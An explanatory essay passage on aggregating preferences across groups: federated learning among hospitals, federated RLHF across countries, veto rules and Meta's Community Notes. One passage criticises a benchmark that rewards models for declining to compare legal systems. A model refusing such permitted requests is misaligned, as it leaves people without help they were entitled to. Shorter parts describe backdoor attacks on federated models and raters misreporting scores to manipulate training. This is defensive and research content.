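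SafeWorld also rewards a warning when a plan breaks a local rule. Its category of questions that models should decline, which includes comparisons of legal systems, is harder to defend. A woman deciding where to live might reasonably want to compare divorce laws, and people campaigning to change a law often point to another country that has done so. Declining to make these comparisons helps whoever benefits from the existing law, even though it may look neutral.

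International human rights law offers another standard. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) points out that it is not the law of any single jurisdiction and that courts and treaty bodies have interpreted it in detail. *UDHRBench* (2026) applies the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to models' answers and finds that the most serious failures came from reasonable-sounding arguments, which ordinary safety filters miss.

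This standard would give the writer in the blasphemy case a better chance of getting help, but applying it still requires judgement. The Universal Declaration allows limits on rights for the sake of morality and public order, and governments disagree about what that permits. Models' answers on such trade-offs are not reliable either. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that they varied with the language and framing of the question. It also recommends testing models against regional agreements such as the African Charter. That would make the standard less Western but bring back some of the disagreement that a universal one was meant to avoid.

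## Federated learning: when a shared model serves a site worse than its own

A country has no easy way to measure whether a chatbot built abroad suits its people, but hospitals that train a medical model together can each test it on their own patients' records. Privacy laws often make it hard to move those records, so some hospitals use federated learning, in which each site trains on its own records and contributes only the resulting weights to the shared model.

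What the model learns from one hospital's patients then reaches all the others. This usually helps, but it can leave a hospital with a worse model than it could have trained alone. These models predict complications or outline lesions, so findings about them apply only roughly to chatbots. They are still useful evidence because researchers can compare the shared model with a local one on the same patients.

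### How federated averaging works

The standard method, federated averaging, comes from a 2017 paper by McMahan and colleagues. Sommers, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FedMann*, carried it out by hand for two American health systems that treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Each round had four steps:

1. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own patients.
2. Each site uploads its new weights and the number of cases it trained on.
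3. A coordinating site averages the weights, counting each site in proportion to its cases.
4. The coordinating site sends the average back, and every site starts the next round from it.

If site *k* has *n*ₖ cases and weights *w*ₖ, and the *K* sites have *N* cases in total, the third step is

*shared weights = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) ÷ N*

This is an aggregation rule, a formula that combines updates from several sites into one.

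Suppose the model has only one number to learn. It gives each scan a score from 0 to 1, and the hospital recalls the patient if the score is above a threshold. Hospitals A and B have 4,000 cases each and find that 0.30 works best. Hospital C has 2,000 cases and finds that 0.70 works best. The shared threshold is

*(4,000 × 0.30 + 4,000 × 0.30 + 2,000 × 0.70) ÷ 10,000 = 0.38*

The change barely affects hospitals A and B, though they now miss the few patients who score between 0.30 and 0.38. C has to recall everyone who scores between 0.38 and 0.70, all of whom it would have sent home. More rounds don't help, because each hospital starts from 0.38 and returns to its own best threshold, and the average is 0.38 again.

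Counting the hospitals equally would raise the threshold to 0.43, which is worse for A and B and still far too low for C. No single threshold suits all three, so the weight given to each hospital determines which one gets the worst fit. A real model has many more parameters and can often handle different kinds of patient differently, which reduces the conflict as long as it has the information to tell them apart.

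### What hospitals gain by sharing

The best-known success is EXAM, a shared model that predicts how much oxygen support a COVID-19 patient will need. A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, developed the original model in March 2020 and began recruiting other institutions in June. By the end of October, 20 institutions across five continents had trained EXAM on about 16,000 cases.

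In *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of the shared model and the local models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For outcomes in the next 24 hours, the shared model's AUC was on average 16% higher than that of the local models when each institution tested on its own patients, and 38% higher when they tested on all the institutions' patients.

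The 38% is a gain in generalisability, or how well a model works at other hospitals. The 16% matters more to a hospital deciding whether to replace its own model, and the shared model did better than the local one at every site. Hospitals that had seen few cases, or mostly mild ones, benefited greatly.

However, the EXAM team had removed some likely disagreements in advance. It avoided inputs that depend on local practice, such as doctors' impressions, and chose to predict outcomes it considered objective, namely death and the kind of oxygen treatment a patient received. Oxygen treatment isn't wholly objective, though, since a hospital with few ventilators will ventilate fewer people.

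Results were more mixed in Ren, Park and colleagues (2025), *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, which covered more than 100,000 operations at two University of Florida hospitals. For eight of nine complications, the shared model did about as well at each hospital as the best local one. The exception was a stay of more than 48 hours in intensive care. These are the AUCs for predicting one before surgery:

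| Model | Gainesville patients | Jacksonville patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Gainesville | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Trained in Jacksonville | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Shared | 0.90 | 0.87 |

If Jacksonville had adopted Gainesville's model, it would have lost a good deal of accuracy. One likely reason is that the code for the main procedure was missing from 36% of Jacksonville's training records but only 5% of Gainesville's. The shared model recovered most of that accuracy, but Jacksonville, the smaller hospital, still did slightly better with its own model.

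Ren and colleagues tried to correct this by discarding enough of Gainesville's data to make the hospitals' datasets equal in size. Jacksonville's AUC for long intensive care stays rose from 0.87 to 0.89, but Gainesville's results became clearly worse. They concluded that rebalancing was a bad idea. However, the experiment was a slightly unfair test of rebalancing, because it discarded data instead of only changing the weight given to each hospital.

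Shared models also beat the average local model in Das, Rafiei and colleagues (2026), *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data*. In one task, five Danish regions predicted how much patients' joint pain would change during an exercise programme. The shared random forest, a model made of many decision trees, explained 34% of the variation, compared with 30% for the average local model. The gap widened when the researchers gave every region less data. In the other task, 27 countries predicted which older people were physically inactive. The paper's abstract and results table give different figures for this task, but the shared model beats the average local one in both.

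These comparisons don't show whether any particular region should adopt the shared model. Das and colleagues tested every model on patients from all the regions together, so a model trained in North Denmark was scored mostly on people who live elsewhere. It could score poorly and still be the best model for North Denmark.

### Sites that would do better alone

In *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (2020), Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a shared model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. For each user, they compared it with a small model trained only on that user's posts. The shared model was less accurate for 7,377 users, or 9.22%.

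Those users tended to write short, simple posts that were unlike anyone else's, such as "gucci gang gucci gang gucci gang". A model trained on that user's posts quickly learns what comes next, while a shared model also has to fit everyone else's.

Retraining without these users barely changed average accuracy, which fell from 20.02% to 20.01%. The sites a shared model serves worst may also be the ones whose departure harms the others least, which would weaken an unusual hospital's position in bargaining for better treatment. However, this result comes from Reddit users, and a hospital with rare cases could be much harder to replace.

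Protection against attackers made the problem worse. A malicious participant can distort an average by sending extreme weights, so some systems use the median instead. In the three-hospital example, the median threshold is 0.30, and hospital C has effectively no influence on it. With median aggregation, 52.15% of Reddit users would have done better alone. Adding random noise and capping each user's influence, which protects privacy, raised the share who would have done better alone from 9.22% to 21.16%. Both methods limit the influence of unusual participants, and neither distinguishes an attacker from an honest person with unusual data.

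Sites can also have conflicting interests in when to stop training. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* (Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. The team had 512 scans, held by the drug company Roche and two academic medical centres, one in Switzerland and one in Germany. They used 380 to develop the model and the rest to test it. Extra rounds of training improved the results at some sites and worsened them at others, so the team stopped after 50 rounds as a compromise.

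Only Roche trained a local model for comparison. On Roche's test scans, the local model's outlines matched the experts' more closely than the shared model's did, with Dice scores (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.88 and 0.80 respectively. The shared model scored 0.71 and 0.66 at the other two centres, but without local models there, it is unclear whether it did better or worse than a local model would have.

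### When hospitals label the same case differently

Hospital C's threshold of 0.70 could have two explanations. Its scanner may produce brighter images, which raise the scores of healthy patients. In that case, all three hospitals would agree about which patients need recalling, and C could fix the problem by adjusting its scores. Or C might choose not to recall a patient whom A would recall on the same scan, because it thinks the harm of needless follow-up outweighs the benefit of catching a few more cases early.

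Differences between hospitals' scanners affect the finding, and more data or a better model may resolve them. But if two hospitals differ in their judgement about whom to recall, no amount of data will make one answer match both hospitals' labels. The model would need the hospital's identity as an input. Federated averaging treats both cases alike because the coordinating site receives only weights and case counts.

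Six German university hospitals ran into this problem when they trained a model to outline three kinds of abnormality on lung scans. *Real-world federated learning in radiology* (Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues, 2024) reports that three of the hospitals drew the outlines by hand, while the other three corrected outlines made by an existing model. The corrected outlines contained more separate pieces, so the shared model was learning from two styles of outline.

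Shared models still beat locally trained ones overall, but adding more hospitals sometimes made the results worse. Bujotzek and colleagues attributed this partly to instructions that were too vague about how to mark the scans. Weighting every hospital equally, instead of by its number of cases, did not remove the problem.

These differences resemble differences in norms more than a difference in patients' ages would, but the resemblance is still limited. The three hospitals had used different software, and nobody there had decided on principle that lesions should come in more pieces. When a difference is accidental like this, it makes sense to agree on one set of instructions. But if hospitals have reasons for labelling cases differently, forcing them to agree would hide a real dispute, and combining their conflicting preferences needs other methods.

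Having doctors at several hospitals label the same scans is a simple way to tell which kind of difference is present. If they agree, the difference lies in the patients or the equipment. The German study did not measure this agreement.

### Adapting the shared model

If the shared model fits a site poorly, the site can fine-tune it on local cases instead of going back to its own model. In the toy example, this would only move hospital C's threshold back towards 0.70, so C would have gained nothing by sharing. With a larger model, C could keep what the model learned about recognising disease from the other hospitals' patients and change only the threshold for recalling someone.

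Yu and colleagues tried four versions of this with the Reddit users. One retrained the whole model and another only its top layer. A third penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for everyone else, much like the anchor in the goblin experiments. The last trained the new model to keep its predictions close to the shared model's. Adaptation cut the share of users who would have done better alone from 9.22% to 0.04% with ordinary averaging, and from 52.15% to 18.72% with the median. The researchers suspect the share stayed higher with the median because it had excluded some users so completely that the shared model was a bad starting point for them.

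These figures seem to come from whichever method worked best for each user, so they probably overstate the benefit of adaptation slightly. The improvement is still very large, and a user can make it without anyone else's permission.

The German hospitals used an even simpler method, averaging the shared and local models' predictions for each scan. This blend had the best average ranking in every comparison that included it. It also worked for hospitals that stayed out of the joint training. Among the three hospitals that drew outlines by hand, blending a local model with one trained by the other two gave an average Dice score of 0.46, against 0.47 for hospitals that had taken part. A hospital can therefore get most of the benefit without contributing, but there would be no shared model if every hospital stayed out.

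Hindawi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make a shared model forget what it learned from other sites. This matters more for corrections than for ordinary accuracy. Suppose hospital A discovers that the model overlooks a rare tumour, and its update fixes this for everyone. If hospital C then fine-tunes the model on records that contain no such tumours, it may undo the fix without anyone there noticing or having considered whether to keep it.

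### Letting a site refuse

In federated learning, a local veto can take the form of an acceptance test. The site sets aside some cases that neither model has trained on, runs both models on them and keeps the better one. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, write the rule as

*accept the shared model if accuracy(shared, held-out cases) > accuracy(local, held-out cases)*

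A hospital that refuses can point to evidence from its own patients, so the other hospitals don't have to trust its motives. They also lose nothing if C merely decides not to use the finished model.

Refusing a shared model during training, however, can make later versions worse. Yashwanth and colleagues simulated sites that applied the test in every round and stopped sending updates whenever the shared model failed it. The early shared models were poor because they averaged very different local ones, so most sites rejected them. The server then received fewer updates, and the next shared model was worse. With ordinary averaging, participation fell to between 0.8% and 11.3%, depending on the data. On one standard image set, the shared model classified only about 17% of images correctly.

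Requiring everyone to take part for the first five rounds raised that figure to 48%. The researchers' own method reached 67%. Each site reports how its accuracy would change if it counted for more or less in the average, and the server looks for weights that keep as many sites as possible above their minimum. Even then, only 51–54% of sites took part. The method also relies on honest reports, and a site that wanted more influence would have a reason to exaggerate its needs.

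These were simulations with small pictures of objects, whereas real hospitals sign agreements and don't leave after one bad round. A sensible agreement could commit hospitals to contributing for a fixed period but leave them free to decide whether to use the resulting model on patients.

The rule also depends on everyone knowing what "better" means. For Roche's scans, the local model had the better Dice score, and 90% of what it marked as lesion was lesion, compared with 74% for the shared model. But the shared model found 89% of the lesion tissue, and the local one found only 85%. A hospital that worries most about missing disease could reasonably choose the shared model, while one that worries about needless tests and frightened patients would keep its own. The acceptance test still involves a value judgement, but it is now in the choice of measure, where fewer people are likely to look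 for it.

Hindawi and colleagues point out that not every site has the expertise to train a local model for comparison, whereas joining the shared training in their study required no knowledge of machine learning. A hospital without that expertise has nothing to compare the shared model with, so the right to refuse that model is of little use to it.

### Votes that bind every site

Another approach lets sites reject an update together. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system for catching backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker trains into a model. In its main example, the attacker makes the model classify cars as birds when the background is striped. After each round, the server sends the new model to ten randomly chosen sites. Each site compares the new model's errors on the site's own data with those of recent accepted models, and votes to reject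 the update if the pattern of errors has changed unusually. If enough sites object, the server discards the update for everyone.

In the experiments, requiring five to seven votes out of ten worked best. With suitable settings, the system caught every attack and wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of honest updates. When the server tested updates alone, it wrongly rejected 11–19% in comparable tests on the same images, so the sites' varied data helped. But honest sites often misjudged a model because their own data were limited. When attackers tailored an update to avoid detection, as many as five of the ten sites could misjudge it.

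Later schemes vary what the sites vote on. In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023), randomly chosen sites vote against the combined model if its score on their own data falls below a threshold, which can be based on the previous round's score. In *FIDELIS* (2025), every site checks and votes on every other site's update, and the server combines only the updates that get more than half the votes.

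Voting makes sense against an attacker, since nobody has a legitimate interest in a model labelling striped cars as birds. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a shared model serves everyone well. Hospital C would lose every vote to A and B. Under a scheme like *FIDELIS*, A and B might even treat C's update as an anomaly and discard it. The shared threshold would then be 0.30, and C would have lost its influence on the model.

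BaFFLe may also reject good corrections. It looks for sudden changes in the errors a model makes on one class of cases, on the assumption that honest training changes them gradually, but a good correction may also change them suddenly. If A's update makes the model much better at spotting one tumour, sites that hold examples of it could vote to reject the update because the change in errors looks unusual.

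One advantage of a majority vote over a local veto is that it can protect sites that can't test for themselves. The two could also work together, with the group voting on whether an update is an attack and each hospital deciding separately whether the finished model is good enough for its patients.

### What the tests can miss

A small hospital may learn little from an acceptance test, as the myeloma study shows. The model predicted which patients would not receive the recommended treatment. The Veterans Affairs system had 4,887 patients and Boston Medical Center had 261, so Boston's model counted for about 5% of the average. On Boston's roughly 105 test patients, its own model had an AUC of 0.70 and the shared model had 0.68, so under a strict rule Boston would keep its own.

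But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.12 in favour of Boston's model to 0.10 in favour of the shared one, so Boston could not tell from this result which was better. Sommers and colleagues also compared how closely each model's predicted risks matched what happened, and on that measure the shared model did better. A small hospital could set a margin in advance and refuse the shared model only if it is clearly worse, though it would then sometimes accept a model that harms its patients a little.

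Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose the shared model fails on a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, and a hospital tests it on 500 cases. The chance that the test includes no patient with the condition is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If it includes one, the mistake lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which a small improvement elsewhere would hide.

BaFFLe detected backdoors even though none of the voting sites held examples of the hidden fault, because the attack also changed the model's answers on ordinary images. A rare failure without such side effects would go undetected. For serious harms, it would be better to collect cases from all the hospitals' past mistakes and have every site test the model on them, if privacy rules allow it.

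The most troubling failure occurs when the hospital's own labels are wrong. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 test patients have heart disease, but its doctors recorded only 60 of them because they tend to dismiss women's symptoms. A local model trained on the same doctors' records learns to miss the same 40 patients and scores 100% against those records. A shared model that diagnoses all 1,000 patients correctly scores 96%, because the records count 40 of its diagnoses as errors. The hospital keeps its own model, on what looks like good evidence, and continues to miss patients like those 40.

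None of these studies tested for this directly, but the multiple sclerosis study gives a milder reason to suspect it. Hindawi and colleagues think the shared model may have lost precision partly because it hadn't adapted to Roche's style of marking lesions. So some of the local model's advantage may come from copying that style, and the scores don't measure whether the style is right.

Before refusing a shared model, a hospital could ask doctors from elsewhere to review the cases where the shared model and its own disagree, without telling them which model gave which answer. In the heart disease example, they would read 40 records instead of 1,000. If the outside doctors side with the shared model, the hospital should probably correct its records and its own practice. If they find both answers defensible, the hospital has a much better reason to refuse than a difference of four percentage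 points.

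## Training one model on groups that disagree

When two countries disagree about how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion, both may be right about the facts. Outside doctors can't settle that disagreement, though they can help two hospitals find out which model reads a scan correctly. If one model has to serve both countries, somebody must combine their preferences.

Researchers have begun to train single models on the judgements of groups that disagree, using federated preference training. In this method, groups judge a model's answers without handing over the data behind their judgements. Whoever runs the training has to choose a formula for combining the judgements, and the formula affects which groups' preferences the model follows.

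### Turning many scores into one

Training repeats four steps:

1. The server puts questions to the current model and sends the answers to every group.
2. Each group scores the answers with its own preference model, which predicts what its members would prefer.
3. The server combines the groups' scores for each answer into one reward, using an aggregation rule.
4. The server uses that reward to train the shared model by reinforcement learning.

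In another design, the groups send back weight updates, as in federated averaging. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) warns that this tends to average the groups' preferences even when they conflict. If the groups send scores instead, the server can combine them using a rule other than averaging.

Let *r*₁ to *r*_N be the scores that *N* groups give an answer. The simplest rules are

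*average reward = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) ÷ N*

*minimum reward = the lowest of r₁, r₂, …, r_N*

Adaptive weighting is a compromise. The server keeps a record of how well the model has done with each group, and gives more weight to groups it has served badly. In the version that Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, propose, each group *g* has a record *h* and a weight *a*:

*new h_g = 0.8 × old h_g + 0.2 × group g's average score this round*

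*a_g = exp((1 − h_g) ÷ 0.1) ÷ (the sum of that expression over all groups)*

*adaptive reward = log[(exp(a₁r₁) + … + exp(a_N r_N)) ÷ N]*

The weights are very sensitive to the records. A group whose record is 0.3 lower than another's gets about 20 times the weight.

Suppose three groups score two policies, meaning two versions of the model that answer differently:

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Minimum |
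|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Policy X wins if policies are ranked by their average score across the groups, and Y wins if they are ranked by their lowest score from any group. If any group can refuse a policy that it scores below 0.5, group C refuses X and only Y is left.

Under the adaptive rule, the winner depends on the groups' past records. If the groups have equal records, X wins by 0.228 to 0.200. If A and B have records of 0.75 and C has a record of 0.70, Y wins by 0.201 to 0.197.

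Averaging the scores allows large gains for A and B to outweigh C's loss. Using the minimum score has the opposite fault, since Y would still rank higher if X scored 1.0 with A and B and 0.59 with C.

### How much the rule matters in practice

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (December 2025), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki compared these three rules and a fourth that counts only the highest score. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, treating each country as one group. One question asks whether Germany has too much influence in the EU, too little or about the right amount. The model had to estimate what share of people would choose each answer or, in a separate task, rank the answers by popularity. It scored well with a country if its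 reply was close to that country's predicted answers.

They also measured how evenly the model served the groups:

*fairness index = the average over all questions of 1 ÷ (1 + (standard deviation of the groups' scores ÷ their mean)²)*

For a single question, scores like policy X's give an index of 0.80, and scores like policy Y's give 1. A policy that scored 0.2 with every group would also get 1, so the index means little without the scores.

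The choice of rule made little difference. When the researchers trained the model to estimate shares with one standard measure of error, the index was 0.98 or 0.99 under all four rules. The maximum rule had a lower average error than the others (0.03 against 0.05) but a slightly higher error for the worst-served country (0.07 against 0.06). In the ranking task with the Borda score, which gives more credit for placing the most popular answers correctly, the adaptive rule had the best average score, 0.61 against 0.58 for the average rule. But the worst-served country scored slightly higher under the average rule, at 0.47 against 0.45 under the adaptive rule.

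The results were probably similar in part because this adaptive rule switched to the plain average whenever the fairness index reached 0.9. On the error measure above, the model's index was 0.98 even before preference training.

APPA, which the same team described in April 2026, switches only at 0.99. The team tested it on Gemma and two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. They also added a set of American opinion surveys, with groups such as Protestants, Republicans, people earning over $100,000 and people who had not finished high school. The table shows some of the scores for the worst-served group. The measures differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

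| Groups, task and model | Untrained | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, ranking, Gemma | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, ranking, Llama | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, estimating shares, Gemma | 0.672 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| US groups, estimating shares, Gemma | 0.658 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| US groups, ranking, Gemma | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
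| US groups, ranking, Llama | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over the average rule. That figure comes from the first row, where training with the average rule left the worst-served country with a lower score than the untrained model did. APPA's gain over the untrained model was 6%. In several other tests, its gain over the average rule was only 2–4%, and the minimum rule beat it in the last row. The results tables give no margins of error, so small differences, such as 0.312 versus 0.315, may be due to chance.

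APPA improved on the average rule in every row, and often on the minimum rule too. Surprisingly, the minimum rule did not do best for the worst-served group, even though it rewards only that group's score. Srewa and colleagues think this is because it ignores useful information from the other groups. A company that adopts the minimum rule to protect the worst-served group could therefore protect it less well than another rule would.

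### Choosing which group's scores to use

Averaging can also go wrong when groups know about different things. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images. Three clients, the equivalent of the groups above, each trained a reward model on a different subject: diagrams, printed material such as books and maps, or the positions of objects. A small network called a router then selected one client's reward model to score each answer.

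With routing, the model answered 80.0% of questions on the three subjects correctly. When the researchers averaged the clients' scores instead, it scored 62.7%, below the 76.4% it scored before this training.

Routing worked only when the clients' scores were put on a common scale, which each client did by subtracting its own mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, accuracy with routing was 62.1%. The example with policies X and Y has the same problem, because group C's 0.2 might come from a strict scorer who only mildly dislikes X.

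In an earlier version of the experiment, Lu and colleagues included a client with a weak reward model. An AI judge gave the trained model's detailed image descriptions a mean score of 4.97 when the researchers averaged the clients' scores and 7.73 when they used routing. Averaging was slightly better for reading text in images, at 8.76 against 8.73.

A router could be useful for countries if the question shows who should judge the answer. For example, a question about Polish inheritance law could go to a Polish reward model. But these clients differed mainly in subject, not values, and the researchers trained the later router to recognise which client an example came from. That training is enough for telling a diagram from a map, but if Poland and Britain disagree about the answer to an identically worded question, the router can only pick one of them to judge for both.

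Another option is to give the groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups and two possible answers. Each group values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike, even by choosing at random, averages 0.5, while a policy that can use each user's group to choose the answer can average 1.

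The method also works when people belong to several groups at once. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of what it could have had from the best single policy for that group, compared with 78% under a method that ignored groups.

This method works only if the company knows the user's group during training and use. A company can usually estimate a user's country, but tailoring answers to religion or sexuality would mean collecting information that is dangerous if misused. Giving different groups different answers also doesn't help people other than the user, such as the woman in Dublin whose photo a Grok user is editing.

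### From survey groups to real countries

The survey experiments differ greatly from negotiations between governments over a chatbot's rules. Nobody in the surveyed countries rated the model's answers. Surveys in many countries omitted some of the questions, so Srewa and colleagues used a small model to predict the missing opinions and treated its predictions as correct in both training and testing. Estimating how many people think Germany has too much influence is also quite different from deciding whether a chatbot should help someone write an article mocking religion.

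The countries did not disagree much in these tests, either. When the untrained Llama model estimated shares, its average score across countries was 0.664 and its worst score for any country was 0.659. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge in the December comparison that the preferences in the Pew surveys may be relatively easy to reconcile, and they recommend testing with preferences that conflict more. The models had at most three billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently.

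Each country counts equally under the average rule, so Canada has as much influence as India. Weighting countries by population would give India about 35 times Canada's influence. Neither choice is obviously right, and international bodies use both in different forms.

People in the same country also disagree with one another. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of ten recent models with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how closely people's answers matched the model's, so most of the variation was among people in the same country.

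On a scale from 0 to 1, Muslims' agreement with the models was 0.035 below average, the largest shortfall of any demographic group in the study. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority were 0.010 below. But the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09, larger than the gap between groups on any single characteristic such as religion or income.

A national average can hide such groups. Suppose 80% of a country's people would score a policy at 0.9 and the other 20% at 0.1. The country's average is 0.74, above the refusal threshold of 0.5, and the minimum rule treats the whole country as a fairly satisfied group.

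Reporting the full range of opinion, as the Pew experiments did, keeps the 20% in the results. But a chatbot usually has to give one reply, and knowing that a fifth of the country would object does not settle what it should say. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) raises the related concern that a model may match a group's average by treating every member as the same typical person.

### When groups exaggerate

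The preference models in these experiments did not misreport their scores to change the result, but a government might. Under the average rule, group C can report 0 for X and 1 for Y instead of its true scores of 0.2 and 0.6. Y then wins by 0.73 to 0.60. If A and B respond by reporting 1 for X and 0 for Y, X wins again by two votes to one, because averaging these scores amounts to taking a majority vote.

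The minimum rule is just as easy to exploit. Group A, which prefers X, can report 0.1 for Y to bring Y's minimum below X's 0.2. Under the adaptive rule, a group can also gain weight in later rounds by consistently reporting low scores. The server can't easily detect false scores, because the privacy that protects a group's members also hides whether its scores reflect their views.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters can manipulate existing methods based on average welfare and those based on minimum welfare. In the worst case for one of the average-based methods, a single dishonest rater can make the resulting policy almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about something the others don't care about.

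They also prove that with *k* raters, any method that removes every incentive to lie can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total welfare, or a third with three raters. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which shows that a rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can turn out very badly for everyone else.

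Their partial remedy uses a median. Under certain assumptions about the data and the available policies, this removes most of the incentive to lie. In the three-group example, taking the median of the scores would select X whatever C reported. As with the hospitals, the protection against manipulation also removes an honest minority's influence.

Other designs reward honest feedback. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes incentives for workers who might otherwise misreport to gain payment or long-term influence. Payment may work for hired raters, but it is unlikely to sway a government that wants to keep a chatbot from discussing a topic.

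### Whom a right of refusal protects

Groups can manipulate a fixed threshold for refusal with the same tactics. If A reports 0.4 for Y, A and C have ruled out both policies between them. The current model then stays in use, which benefits anyone who wanted no change.

Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, avoid this deadlock by giving each coalition a veto in proportion to its size. With three equal groups, each can rule out its least favourite models, up to just under a third of the total, and two groups that agree can rule out just under two thirds. The researchers prove that at least one model always survives. Because the rule uses each group's ranking of the models, a group gains nothing by inflating its scores unless that changes the ranking.

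In one of their examples, nine out of ten participants want the same model and the tenth wants something very different. Rules that protect the worst-off give everyone a value of 0.1, although the nine could have had 1.0 without the tenth. Under the proportional veto, the nine get about 0.9 and the tenth about 0.01. Giving the tenth so little is a good result if the tenth has faulty data, but a poor one if the tenth is a persecuted minority.

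*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a setting that shifts this kind of rule between majority power and minority protection. Groups can still lie about their rankings. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) shows that a voter who expects the worst can quickly work out a useful lie.

But a group in the minority may not need protection. Suppose policy X stops a chatbot from helping to identify gay people from their messages, while policy Y only adds a warning. Governments A and B score X at 0.9. Government C scores it at 0.2 because its police want to use the chatbot for this. These are the same numbers as before, so the minimum rule again selects Y, and a right of refusal lets C block X for everyone. The scores can be the same for a small country resisting foreign values and a government that wants to persecute its own citizens.

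A provider could keep such protections out of the scoring and make them part of the global floor. It could also let C refuse them only within its own borders, which would protect gay people in A and B but not those in C, who are in the most danger.

Another possibility is to treat gay people in all three countries as a fourth group. If they score X at 0.9 and Y at 0.1, X wins under the minimum rule, because its lowest score is now higher than Y's. If any group can reject an option it scores below 0.5, C still excludes X, and the new group excludes Y. The result depends on who counts as a group as well as on the formula. People would also have to report the new group's preferences, and gay people in C may not be able to answer a survey safely.

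## Meta's plan to take Community Notes beyond the United States

Community Notes is a system in which volunteers add corrections to misleading social media posts. It uses people's votes to identify who usually disagrees with whom, whereas researchers in the preference experiments decided in advance which groups would count. Twitter, now X, developed the system with American users. Meta has adopted it in the United States for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and wants to use it in countries where people may disagree about different things.

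### From fact-checkers to volunteers

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop working with professional fact-checkers in the United States. Under its fact-checking programme, which began in 2016, accredited organisations rate suspicious posts and Meta decides what to do about them. It can add context, show a post to fewer people or notify those who shared it, according to LatamChequea (2026), a network of Latin American fact-checkers. According to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), volunteers could write and rate notes from 18 March, and on 7 April Meta ended the programme in the United States and began publishing notes.

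A note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. Volunteers can add notes to opinions and to politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking. A note does not reduce a post's reach, whereas a "false" rating from a fact-checker could.

In November 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, agreed to advise on the expansion. Meta asked which countries, if any, it should leave out and how to weigh the reasons against each other, but it asked the Board not to examine the product's design or the algorithm. This restriction was awkward because Meta had listed as a risk that people in some countries divide by ethnicity more than by political ideology, and how much that matters depends on the algorithm.

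The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published on 26 March 2026, sets out conditions under which Meta should delay the expansion or leave a country out. It neither endorses nor opposes the expansion as a whole. It also discusses the Community Notes algorithm.

### How the algorithm chooses notes

Meta built its system from X's published code and has not told the Board of any major difference, so the Board relied mostly on what researchers know about X's version. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022) while they worked at Twitter. An earlier version selected a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that a group of users could exploit by voting together.

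The newer method tries to predict how each person will rate each note, with 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful":

*predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n*

Here μ is how readily people rate notes as helpful in general, and i_u is how generous rater *u* is compared with others. The last term accounts for viewpoint. If the model uses one axis, f_u is the rater's position on it and f_n is the note's. Their product is positive when the two match, so the model predicts higher ratings for notes that suit the rater's views.

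The remaining term, i_n, is the part of note *n*'s helpfulness that neither generosity nor shared views explain. The system finds the values that best fit all past ratings and publishes a note if its i_n is high enough.

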